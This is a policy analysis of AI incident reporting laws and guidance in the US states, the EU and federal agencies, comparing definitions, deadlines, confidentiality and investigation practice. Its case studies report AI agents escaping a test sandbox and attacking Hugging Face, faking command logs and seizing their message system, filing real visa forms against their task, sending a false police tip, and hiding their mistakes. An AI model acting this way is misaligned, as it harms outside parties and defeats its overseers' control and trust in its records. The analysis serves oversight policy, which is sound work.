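Some voluntary registers already accept near misses. The AI Incident Database, a public collection open to submissions from anyone, covers "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment", as Sidhu and colleagues quote it. This is close to the ordinary meaning of a near miss, whereas the federal agencies' "control near-miss" concerns how close an agent came to breaching its limits, whether or not anyone was in danger.

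In the hospital pharmacy described earlier, an overwritten dose that a pharmacist catches is a near miss in the ordinary sense. It is probably also a full control incident, because the agent did something significant outside its task of reordering stock. It would have been a control near-miss if the software had blocked the agent's attempt to change the record. A regulator that merges figures from both kinds of register will therefore count some events as both near misses and incidents.

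### Training, testing and internal use

AI agents can affect outsiders before a company releases them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people nineteen times in ten evaluation runs.

The three state laws do not exclude such events. Their definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's development, storage and use as well as its deployment, and the reporting form must include whether the incident involved internal use. In California's statute, only the deception clause is limited to incidents outside an evaluation, although Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes the whole reporting duty as limited in this way.

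The exemption makes sense because testers deliberately tempt models to deceive them, and if developers had to report every resulting deception, those who tested most thoroughly would have the most to report. But the exemption covers only evaluations designed to bring out deception. If a model unexpectedly deceived its developer during a test of programming skill, the exemption would not apply, and the developer would have to report the deception only if it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

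It is less clear whether the EU requires a provider to report what an unreleased model does in a test, because the EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes pre-market research and prototypes. The federal guidance does cover testing, because a control incident can occur during an agent's "development, evaluation, or use" and need not affect anyone outside the company. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from an AI governance think tank, recommends that mandatory reporting also cover training, evaluation and internal use.

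A reporting rule can protect testing by exempting events that stay inside the test. The exemption should end once an agent reaches a real system or a real person, because the agent's stage of development makes no difference to those affected.

### Safety, security and rights

At a NIST workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon proposed two categories of AI incident (*AI Incident Management*, 2026). The first is attacks on AI systems, such as model theft or poisoned training data, and the second is harm that AI causes through misuse or malfunction. If an agent breaks into another company's computers on its own initiative, the incident is hard to classify because it is a malfunction for the developer and a security breach for the victim.

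The October guidance defines a control incident as one where the AI system is the source of the trouble, and a cybersecurity incident as one where a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, but a control incident can also have nothing to do with computer security, for example if an agent makes unauthorised payments or operates machinery in ways its operator had ruled out.

However, only uninstructed actions count. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them, the guidance treats the agent as instructed, so its actions are not primarily a control incident. The distinction helps engineers fix the fault, but it's a poor basis for deciding what companies must report. A company that finds its agent has sent customer records to a stranger may need weeks to work out whether an attacker caused it. A mandatory rule should cover the event whatever its cause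 and let the company add the cause later.

Only the EU makes violations of rights reportable. If an AI system rejects job applicants because of their ethnicity, this could be a serious incident under the AI Act, but in California it would not be a critical safety incident, however widespread the discrimination. Violations may still go unreported in the EU, because rejected applicants usually cannot tell why the system rejected them. Sidhu and colleagues note that companies may be unable to detect harms with diffuse effects unless the people affected complain. Outside researchers with access to many decisions are more likely to find discrimination than a reporting system that depends on someone noticing an event.

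### How severe an event must be

The state laws set uneven severity thresholds. The catastrophic-risk clause applies only above 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, but one bodily injury is enough if it results from loss of control or from interference with a model's weights. In New York, a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count towards the $1 billion.

Suppose a model gives expert help with a chemical attack that kills ten people. Arguably, none of the three laws requires a report, because the developer has not lost control of the model, nobody has accessed or altered the weights without permission, and fewer than 50 people have died. In the EU, a single death could require a report if the model led to it directly or indirectly.

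The words "single incident" are also ambiguous. If agents running on one model stole $600 from each of two million people, the $1.2 billion total would cross the threshold only if the thefts counted as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count repeated failures among the field's unsolved problems. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU, and found no mechanism for adding up related incidents that individually fall below the threshold. A rule could add together all events that involve the same model and the same failure within, say, 90 days.

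The federal guidance leaves a severity scale for incidents to future work and meanwhile advises each company to set its own criteria. That is workable for an internal response plan, but companies may rate similar incidents differently.

### One company's judgement or an objective trigger

In California, a developer's duty to report begins when it discovers a critical safety incident. In New York, the duty begins when the developer either determines that such an incident occurred or learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one did, according to the New York State Legislature's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). Illinois also uses the reasonable-belief test.

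The difference matters while a company is still investigating. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government after discovering that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal for the country's Medicare system. OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its internal investigation. Under a discovery rule, a company can argue that it has not discovered a reportable incident until its investigation ends. Under a reasonable-belief rule, a court can consider what the company knew in the first week.

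Both kinds of rule still rely heavily on the company to judge whether deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" or whether an agent's actions were "significant". The federal definition also depends on limits that the operator itself chose. If an operator confines its agents to one folder, it has a possible control incident whenever an agent leaves that folder, while an operator that lets its agents use the whole network may have nothing to record when they do the same thing. Counting implicit policies reduces this difference, but then somebody has to decide what the second operator had implicitly forbidden.

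An objective trigger avoids some of this. The law could require a report whenever an agent enters another organisation's computer system without permission, or whenever a company shuts down an agent for exceeding its task. Officials can check afterwards whether either happened. Lists of such triggers tend to cover only the kinds of accident that have already happened, so whoever drafts the law would want to add a general clause for unexpected events, even though applying it will require judgement.

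### Two events from 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, call it the most prominent in a series of AI safety incidents over several months. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a Bloomberg report that three models took part. OpenAI disclosed the event publicly and notified the EU's AI Office.

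*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the other, less dramatic event. Anthropic was testing a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model went to the State Department's live website and submitted the real form instead. The department received 20 incomplete visa applications from it in May and August. It processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and disclosed it in October.

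The table applies each definition to both events. Except for California's answer on Hugging Face, the entries are interpretations of the text, not official rulings.

| Definition | Hugging Face compromise | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Not reportable, according to state officials | Apparently not; no injury and no known deception of the developer |
| RAISE and SB 315, from January 2027 | Probably the same answer, as the definition is the same | Apparently not |
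| RAISE as first passed (replaced) | Probably; the agents acted unasked and controls failed | Doubtful; the model acted unasked, but little suggested mass harm |
| EU "serious incident", text of the Act | Disputed | Probably not; none of the four harms is apparent |
| EU "serious incident", with the Commission's guidance | Yes, as a cybersecurity breach | Probably not, if no system was compromised |
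| US "control incident" (voluntary) | Yes | Probably, if the filings were "significant" |
| US "control near-miss" (voluntary) | No; it went further than that | Only if the filings were not "significant" |
| OECD "AI incident" | Arguable, as harm to property | Probably a hazard |
| AI Incident Database | Yes | Probably, as near harm |

California officials said the Hugging Face compromise did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI. A spokesperson for the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. That is a sensible reading of the law, but it does not address the unusual fact that the AI company's own models carried out this attack.

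SB 53 lists both a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and an escape from the developer's control among the ways a catastrophe can occur, but the damage in this event was far too small to qualify. The deception clause comes closest to covering the event because it does not require an injury. To use it, the state would have to show that the models deceived OpenAI, not only Hugging Face, and did so in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

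Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to notify the EU of the attack. Fischer and Presta say the Act's definition arguably doesn't cover it, because it caused no death or injury, did not disrupt critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental right and did no serious harm to property. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that it was reportable, but that future incidents may not be. The Commission's guidance favours reporting but cannot settle the question. OpenAI's notification doesn't settle it either, because a cautious company may report an event without accepting that it had to. The AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, which could produce the first official answer.

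The visa applications could count as one incident, because one fault explains them all, as two, because they fell in two separate months, or as twenty. A harm-based definition would leave them out because nobody was hurt, but they show that a model may switch to the real system when the practice one breaks, which is relevant to any company that tests agents on imitation websites. In another episode that Anthropic disclosed, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Two such cases from one developer don't establish a trend, but a regulator that received similar reports from several developers could find out whether there is one.

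### How wide to draw the definition

GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses. It observes that although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, the public learned of the recent breakouts only from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that agents had breached and the developers' disclosures. Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met the state laws' definition. With a threshold this high, an official register could stay empty through a year of serious failures, and readers might mistake that for evidence of safety.

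A government that followed GovAI's advice would be among the first to require reports of near misses. Schwab and colleagues found no such duty in any of the twenty jurisdictions they studied, as of July 2026. They add that Gomez and colleagues had earlier found the same gap in SB 53 and the EU AI Act. Mature high-risk industries, by contrast, routinely track near misses, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

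The main objection to a wide definition is that officials would receive more reports than they could read. Sidhu and colleagues warn that automated monitoring already produces large numbers of alerts that people have to check. As an invented example, suppose one developer's agents carry out a million tasks a day and one task in 10,000 sets off an alert that might be a near miss. That makes 36,500 reports a year. Five officials who each read ten reports a day for 220 days would get through 11,000 of them. If 1 per cent of the reports deserve a closer look, officials reading at random would find about 110 of those 365. Under a narrower rule that brought in 2,000 reports, including 200 of the important ones, they could read every report and find all 200.

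Wider duties also cost developers money, because staff have to sort the alerts and write the reports. Candid accounts of close calls could also help someone sue the company, unless the law protects those accounts. A duty based only on automatic alerts would probably miss many incidents. A study of production incidents in generative AI cloud services, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that people, not automated monitors, had reported 38.3 per cent of them, though not all of the incidents were safety failures.

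These drawbacks are a stronger reason to vary the kind of report than to leave near misses out. A developer could file a separate report for each event in which an agent affected an outside system or person, and send only counts and short descriptions of the rest. All three state laws already require large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Adding a tally of near misses to these summaries would require no new office and little new paperwork. The regulator could then ask for details if a count rose sharply.

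Covering more kinds of events still leaves out the many models that fall below a threshold based on computing power. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo on New York's law from Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab (Matias and Zhang, 2026), points out that such a threshold is a poor indicator of what an agent can do once somebody connects it to tools. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm that adapts as it spreads. California and Illinois only encourage developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold.

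With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the developer often has nothing to report because it cannot see what users do. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to extend along the whole supply chain, with thresholds that account for a system's autonomy, its tools and where it is used. This would cover the companies able to notice an incident, but also thousands of businesses that have never heard of a "critical safety incident", so the memo's further suggestion to make reporting less burdensome matters as much as the duty itself. A workable rule might require reports from companies above a certain size that run agents commercially, and offer everyone else a simple voluntary form. Criminals running an open model on their own computers will not report incidents, so a regulator has to rely on victims and security researchers for those cases.

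## Setting up the reporting channel

Defining reportable events has no effect unless someone files a report and someone else reads it. Other hazardous industries have spent decades building systems for this. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim examine nine such industries in the United States: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They group the choices involved in designing a reporting system into seven dimensions, which the table applies to California's SB 53.

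| Dimension | Options | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning or accountability | Some of both |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims or other outsiders; a regulator or another body | Developers must report and the public may; the state's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety, and some breaches of security |
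| Level of risk materialisation | Hazards, hazards exposed to the outside world, near misses or harm | Almost entirely harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for frontier developers |
| Anonymity of reporters | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, with an exemption from public-records law |
| What follows a report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | A yearly anonymised summary for the legislature and governor |

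### Why one system rarely serves both goals

A reporting system for safety learning, which aims to prevent the next failure, depends on people volunteering their own mistakes, so whoever runs it has to promise not to punish them. A system for accountability needs the power to punish, because it collects reports to hold someone responsible. Wei and Heim conclude that systems with both goals are rare in practice because the two goals often call for opposite designs. If an engineer's voluntary note about a near miss goes straight to an agency that can fine the employer, the employer has good reason to discourage such notes.

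Wei and Heim chose industries with well-developed reporting, so their review covers arrangements that survived and can't show how often combined systems fail. It is still plausible that legal protection encourages reporting. In a survey of healthcare providers that they cite, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept the reports out of court proceedings. Survey answers are weaker evidence than observed behaviour, but there is some behavioural evidence from aviation.

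American airlines must report certain accidents and collisions to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can act against them. The FAA also has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for pilots, flight attendants, dispatchers, air traffic controllers and other staff. It delegated the best-known one, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to NASA, which does not regulate airlines.

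A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude can report the mistake to NASA, which removes the identifying details. With some exceptions, the FAA may not use the report in enforcement. Under the FAA's advisory circular on the programme, filing a report can also spare the pilot a fine or a suspended licence, though the agency may still record the violation. The pilot loses this benefit if the act was deliberate or criminal, if it led to an accident, if the FAA found another violation in the previous five years, or if the pilot filed the report more than ten days after the violation. The programme has received more than two million reports since 1975, and Wei and Heim credit it with information that no other source provided.

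The Federal Railroad Administration copied the model, again with NASA as host, and largely failed. Only 23 of about 800 American railroads took part, and some withdrew because they thought the programme ineffective. A neutral host and a promise of confidentiality are evidently not enough. The FAA had involved the aviation industry in the design from the start, and it runs some of its other voluntary programmes jointly with labour unions.

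Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would join as readily as airlines did. Developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details, and AI workers have almost no unions. A regulator that works as closely with industry as the FAA does might also end up serving the industry's interests. Pilots mainly fear losing their licences, which the FAA can promise not to take away. AI engineers have no licence and mainly fear their employers, so a regulator's promise protects them less without the whistleblower protection that some disclosure laws provide.

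A pair of channels for AI could still work in a similar way. Suppose a developer's agent tries forty times to connect to a hospital's server, and a firewall blocks every attempt. An engineer sends a note about this to a body that cannot fine anyone. The body removes the names and looks for similar cases at other companies. If the agent gets through on its forty-first attempt, the developer must report that to the regulator, regardless of what the engineer has already filed. The regulator cannot demand the engineer's note, but it can use the developer's logs to prove what happened. If the protection covered the event as well as the note, a company could escape responsibility for a serious failure by reporting it voluntarily first.

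The EU has a single reporting channel for frontier models, the AI Office, which receives reports of serious incidents and can also seek fines from the provider. The office opened an investigation after OpenAI's notice of the Hugging Face attack, and this could lead another provider to decide that it is safer not to report an event when it is unsure whether the event counts. One case isn't enough to tell whether providers are doing this. The office also has a reason to be strict, because if it accepted thin reports without complaint, it would soon receive only thin reports. If a separate body received reports of near misses, the office could stay strict about serious incidents.

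In the United States, the federal government has only voluntary reporting. According to Hoefer, the October 2026 guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA creates channels for sharing control incidents and near misses with those agencies. But Fischer and Presta point out that no federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agents have broken out. Any such requirement therefore has to come from the states.

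### Who reports, and to whom

Developers know the most about their models, but other people may notice an incident first. OpenAI didn't know about the attack on Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it several weeks later, according to *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026). A channel open only to developers would have received no report of the attack during those weeks.

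Additional sources also fill in details. A study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91 per cent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff filed 7 per cent of all the reports and added information to another 7 per cent that others had filed.

Members of the public rarely report problems to the government. In a European Commission poll, 81 per cent of consumers who reported a problem with a product went to the retailer or service provider, 26 per cent to the manufacturer and only 10 per cent to a government agency. A public hotline is therefore a poor substitute for requiring companies that sell AI services to take complaints and pass on the serious ones. Since 2023, China has required providers of generative AI to offer users a complaints channel and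 to report illegal content to the government.

SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from anyone. OpenAI announced its own framework in September 2026. Wheatley describes it as a way for users to report misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that departs from human intentions. The company also disclosed six incidents at the time. In some, agents had made up data, put files on the public internet without permission or hidden their mistakes.

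Public channels attract ordinary complaints, so someone has to separate reports that a chatbot was rude from reports that it explained how to make a poison. A form can do much of this sorting by asking whether anyone was hurt, whether the system acted without instructions, and whether the problem is ongoing.

Deciding which government bodies should receive reports can be just as hard. In the US, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements, some of which duplicate one another. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) argues that policymakers should harmonise these requirements by tying each one to a public purpose. Applying that test to AI would remove any reporting requirement whose recipient cannot name a decision that the reports inform.

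Many countries send AI reports through channels built for other purposes. Schwab and colleagues found this across the twenty jurisdictions they studied, where four in five of the bodies responsible for governing AI have mandates older than general-purpose models. Reporting duties fall on the firms those bodies already supervised, which mostly use AI rather than build it. If one model causes problems at a bank, a hospital and a telephone company, three regulators may each receive one report, and none will see a pattern.

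A shared reporting office can solve this without a new law for every sector. The US Coast Guard runs a National Response Center that takes reports of chemical spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and forwards each to the agency responsible. An equivalent for AI would also give companies a number to call. Fischer and Presta report that when OpenAI finally told the Australian government about the breach of the Medicare statistics portal, it emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI was at fault for not finding a better contact, but other companies would have no excuse for doing the same if there were a well-publicised contact staffed at all hours.

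### How fast

The American deadlines in the table come from Fischer and Presta. The European ones come from the EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which providers can voluntarily sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act itself only requires a report "without undue delay".

| Rule | First report due | Counted from |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Discovery of the incident |
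| RAISE Act and SB 315, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights; 10 days for a death; 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Learning that the model was involved |

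The EU Code gives developers five days to report a stolen model and ten to report a death. This order makes sense if the deadline depends on how much harm officials can still prevent. A thief can copy stolen weights again every day, and a failing power grid can bring down hospitals, whereas a death often leaves only an investigation to run. But sometimes the cause of a death is still active. If a chatbot has talked one user into suicide, millions of others may be using it during those ten days. California's 24-hour rule handles such cases better because it applies when someone is in imminent danger, whatever kind of harm has already happened.

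Short deadlines can lead to reports that contain little information. After 72 hours, a company may know that its agent entered a stranger's network but not why, and a lawyer may advise it to write as little as possible. Wei and Heim suggest a phased duty, with a brief notice soon after discovery and details later. The EU Code works this way, requiring signatories to send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days after that. Under such a rule, an unfinished investigation would not have justified a delay in OpenAI's notice of the Medicare breach.

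### Three clocks

All these deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, but an incident can go undetected long before then. A regulator therefore needs three dates for each incident: when it occurred, when the developer detected it, and when the developer reported it. These dates distinguish late detection from late reporting, which have different causes and need different remedies.

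In the Philadelphia case, one of Anthropic's models sent the city's police a false tip in July 2026. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip, most of which passed before Anthropic knew about it. If, for example, the tip arrived on 15 July, Anthropic found it on 25 September and the police heard on 5 October, the total delay was 82 days, and a rule requiring a report within 72 hours of detection would have cut it only to 75. Better monitoring of test agents could have shortened the delay far more.

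In the Medicare breach, by contrast, the month's delay came after OpenAI had discovered it. If the breach had been reportable under American state law, the company would have missed California's deadline by about two weeks and New York's by almost four. A stricter deadline would have helped here, though the email to a public inbox raises the question of when a report counts as made. A sensible rule would count it as made when it reaches a designated contact, because an email can't protect anyone until someone reads it.

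In the Gemini case, Google's model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Deadlines like those in the table cover notice to an authority, not to the public or to victims. A developer could report to a state office within 72 hours while the companies its model had entered still didn't know they needed to change their passwords and check their records. Victims should be notified under a separate deadline, probably the shortest one.

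The case also shows a gap in the state laws. They require the developer to report, but an outside tester may see the breach first, and the reporting period starts only when the developer finds out. A law could require testers to tell the developer within a day, or developers could include this requirement in their contracts with testers.

Companies have disclosed agent breakouts weeks or months after they occurred, and sometimes only after independent researchers found them, according to *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune.

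If the reporting deadline runs from discovery, a developer that monitors its agents poorly discovers fewer incidents and so has fewer to report. American health-privacy rules address the same problem by treating a data breach as discovered on the day the organisation would have known of it with reasonable diligence. New York's and Illinois's reasonable-belief test only partly solves the problem, because it still depends on facts that the developer has actually learned. An AI law could borrow the diligence standard. It could also require every report to give the dates on which the incident occurred, was discovered and was reported, so that the regulator can see how long each company takes to notice incidents and to report them.

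### Penalties for silence

Requiring companies to report incidents does bring in reports. One analysis cited by Wei and Heim estimated that 90 per cent of the reports in MedWatch, the US Food and Drug Administration's central database, came from device manufacturers that had to file them. Mandatory reporting may also change behaviour. A 2023 study by Kesari found that when states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general, consumers' complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1 per cent, possibly because companies became more careful.

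Companies also look for exceptions. Some of the state laws that Kesari studied exempted encrypted data, and companies used this exemption even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. States that closed the loophole had 13.1 per cent fewer complaints about data breaches. Car manufacturers similarly exploited vagueness when the American road-safety regulator asked them for documents about defects. They denied that the defects existed or had anything to do with safety, and one later recalled its cars for the problems the regulator had identified. An AI developer could likewise dispute whether a model's deception "materially" increased the risk of a catastrophe.

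The maximum fines for failing to report vary widely. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, but only against large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but they face no fine under the act if they don't. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

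The maximum fine of $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. If the company thinks there is a one-in-five chance that outsiders will uncover an incident it has hidden, the expected fine is at most $200,000, while a candid report might help a plaintiff win many times that amount. In this example, the fine gives the company little reason to report, and its main reason is the embarrassment of being caught. California could raise the fine, make detection more likely by encouraging victims and employees to come forward, or reduce what an honest report costs the company.

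### Confidentiality

When a company reports an incident, journalists and competitors might read the report, a plaintiff might use it in court, and a regulator might penalize the company for what it reveals. Protecting the company from one of these risks does not necessarily protect it from the others.

Incident reports under the RAISE Act and SB 53 are exempt from public-records law, so a journalist cannot obtain them by asking the state. The exemption helps protect trade secrets and information about security flaws the developer has not yet fixed. But a plaintiff can still demand the company's own copy in a lawsuit, so companies still have a legal reason to put little in writing.

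Companies can keep product defects from the public for years through confidential settlements and court orders, and an exemption from disclosure with no time limit could do the same for AI incidents. California's yearly summary will be anonymous, but so few companies train models above the state's threshold that readers may guess which one had the accident. A better compromise would be for the state to keep a report private for a fixed period, say 90 days, while the developer fixes the problem, and then publish what happened, withholding only the details that an attacker could use.

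Fear of reprisals is one of the main reasons employees don't report, and it persists even in anonymous systems. Anonymity also makes it hard for investigators to ask follow-up questions. Confidential reporting, where the recipient knows the employee's name but removes it before passing the report on, usually suits employees better. Companies filing mandatory reports have less need for anonymity or confidentiality, and most of the mandatory systems that Wei and Heim reviewed let the recipient know which company is reporting.

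### Safe harbours and the White House task force

In October 2026 the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, demanded that developers disclose incidents involving their models immediately. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports its leaders' warning that "delayed notification" and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". They put Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, in charge of building a system for AI companies to alert the government to breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). But they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first official meeting, on 15 October. To enforce the demand, the government would therefore have to rely on its influence over the companies and whatever existing powers it could find, and companies had no deadline or definition to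 check themselves against.

The task force met again on 12 November. Reuters reported that Michael described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. Members also discussed how to get operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. Later that month the task force advised agencies to treat a company flexibly for 12 months or more if it voluntarily and in good faith shares information about security flaws and attacks. The 12-month figure comes from Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026), which summarises a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

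A White House memo to federal agencies followed in December. According to *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* (Stan, 2026), the memo eases liability for companies and gives agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reporting of cyber threats. In November's recommendation, 12 months was instead the minimum relief for a company that reported. A company would want to know which meaning applies before it reports its own weak security.

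The relief was for companies that suffer AI-driven attacks, while the October warning was for companies whose models cause them, so the sequence was not a retreat from threatening AI developers to protecting them. In the summer's best-known case, Hugging Face might have qualified for the relief, but OpenAI would not have. A developer whose own network comes under attack could presumably apply as a victim. It is less clear whether a developer could apply if its own agents attacked its systems, since it would be both the victim and the cause.

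This difference also explains how the administration could offer relief two months after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had refused to give AI companies a "liability shield". *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Bessent was responding to what he described as a request from the companies to be relieved of liability while people inside them warned of extinction. He said that OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face incident. A general shield would free developers from paying for harm their products do to others, without requiring any information in return. The November proposal limits only what regulators can do, for a time, to a company that has given them useful information. For example, a bank could tell its supervisor that an AI agent got in through an old server, and the supervisor would hold off on punishing the bank for the server.

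Relief for victims should improve detection, because victims are sometimes the first to notice an incident, but it gives developers no reason to be candid about their own near misses. A safe harbour for developers could, as in aviation, cover voluntary reports of events that hurt nobody and exclude deliberate acts, late reports and false statements. Developers would still be liable for any harm they cause, so the safe harbour is compatible with Bessent's refusal.

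Broader protections have met opposition. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, opposes a Senate proposal that would limit both the liability of major technology companies and states' power to act against them. EPIC's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement* objects in particular to the timing, because the rapid spread of AI increases the threat to people's data. The objection is strong against unconditional protection but weaker against protection that depends on a company reporting promptly and accurately, though the regulator would then need a way to check the report.

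Companies may also lose existing legal protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was due to expire in December 2026, protects companies from claims that they broke wiretapping and surveillance rules by monitoring their networks for threats. The government already worries that it knows too little about growing threats, and the law's expiry could make that problem worse, according to *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026).

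The Indian government's November 2025 AI Governance Guidelines separate learning from punishment more explicitly. They recommend a national database of AI incidents that would not penalise those who report to it. Since 2022, India's computer emergency response team has also required organisations to report listed cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours. Together, the database and the six-hour rule would resemble aviation's two channels. But the six-hour rule does not cover harm that a model causes without being attacked, such as by giving dangerous medical advice, and reporting such harm to the database would be voluntary.

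### Signs that a channel is failing

Officials can check for most of these signs with the reports they already hold and a subscription to a newspaper:

- The register stays empty while journalists, victims or researchers keep revealing serious incidents.
- Victims usually contact the regulator before the developer does.
- Most reports arrive on the last permitted day, contain little detail and never receive an update.
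- The gap between occurrence and detection grows, or companies leave the date of occurrence blank.
- A few companies file nearly all the voluntary reports, as happened with the 23 railroads, or participants start to withdraw.
- Reports of near misses fall sharply after the regulator uses a voluntary report in an enforcement case.
- Companies send serious incidents to the penalty-free channel and nothing to the mandatory one.
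- Several agencies hold reports about the same model, and none of them knows about the others.
- Companies argue more often about whether an event meets the definition than about what caused it.
- The regulator has never penalised a late report, although the dates show that some were late.

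## Investigating incidents and passing on the lessons

SB 53 requires an incident report to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. It doesn't require the cause, so another developer reading the report would learn that an accident had happened but not how to avoid a similar one. Requiring the cause immediately could lead to premature and unreliable reports, according to *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers.

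After an incident report arrives, someone has to investigate. Investigators need to secure the logs, identify which agent and company were responsible, reconstruct the events, find the causes and recommend changes. Later, someone has to check that the company made the changes and pass the lessons on to other developers.

The best-documented example is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026. Reports from two investigations came out on 26 August. OpenAI's was 37 pages long, and one by the independent research organisations METR and Redwood Research was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

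### Preserving the logs

According to Sidhu and colleagues, investigators need records of what an agent did and of changes to its task and permissions. They also need organisational records, such as the safeguards a company had documented and how staff were supposed to raise concerns. An investigator who finds a software fault still needs the organisational records to learn why nobody fixed it.

The records also have to go back far enough. OpenAI traced the first message between its agents to 12 May, 68 days before the security alert that led it to uncover the attack. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost that message.

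Agents may tamper with the logs too. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that over 7 per cent of the transcripts reviewed contained faked records of commands. All the fakes found were small and easy to spot. METR found no case of an agent deleting a log, but could not rule it out, because agents had gained control of the system that held their messages by the day before OpenAI copied the messages. Logs should therefore go to a separate system that the agents cannot change. According to Hoefer, the October 2026 federal guidance also calls for tamper-resistant logs.

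Repairs can also destroy evidence. When OpenAI rebuilt a compromised internal service in early July, it first saved a copy of the service's storage, and the rebuild then wiped the message board that agents had improvised there. A preservation rule should require such a copy before any repair, unless the repair is too urgent to wait.

### Identifying the agent and the developer

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. According to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, the public learned on 21 July that the agent was OpenAI's. OpenAI says its staff discovered the attack on 19 and 20 July, when a security alert led them to the agents and then to the connection with Hugging Face, and that they informed Hugging Face. Wheatley instead says that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face several weeks later.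 The published dates fit OpenAI's version better, because OpenAI made its public statement only ten days after the first break-in.

At OpenAI, many research workloads shared one login for the compromised service. A shared login makes it harder to tell which agent did what, and OpenAI has since removed it from new workloads. GovAI recommends that regulators require more reliable attribution and specify which data developers must keep. Giving every agent its own login would be an easy first step toward better attribution.

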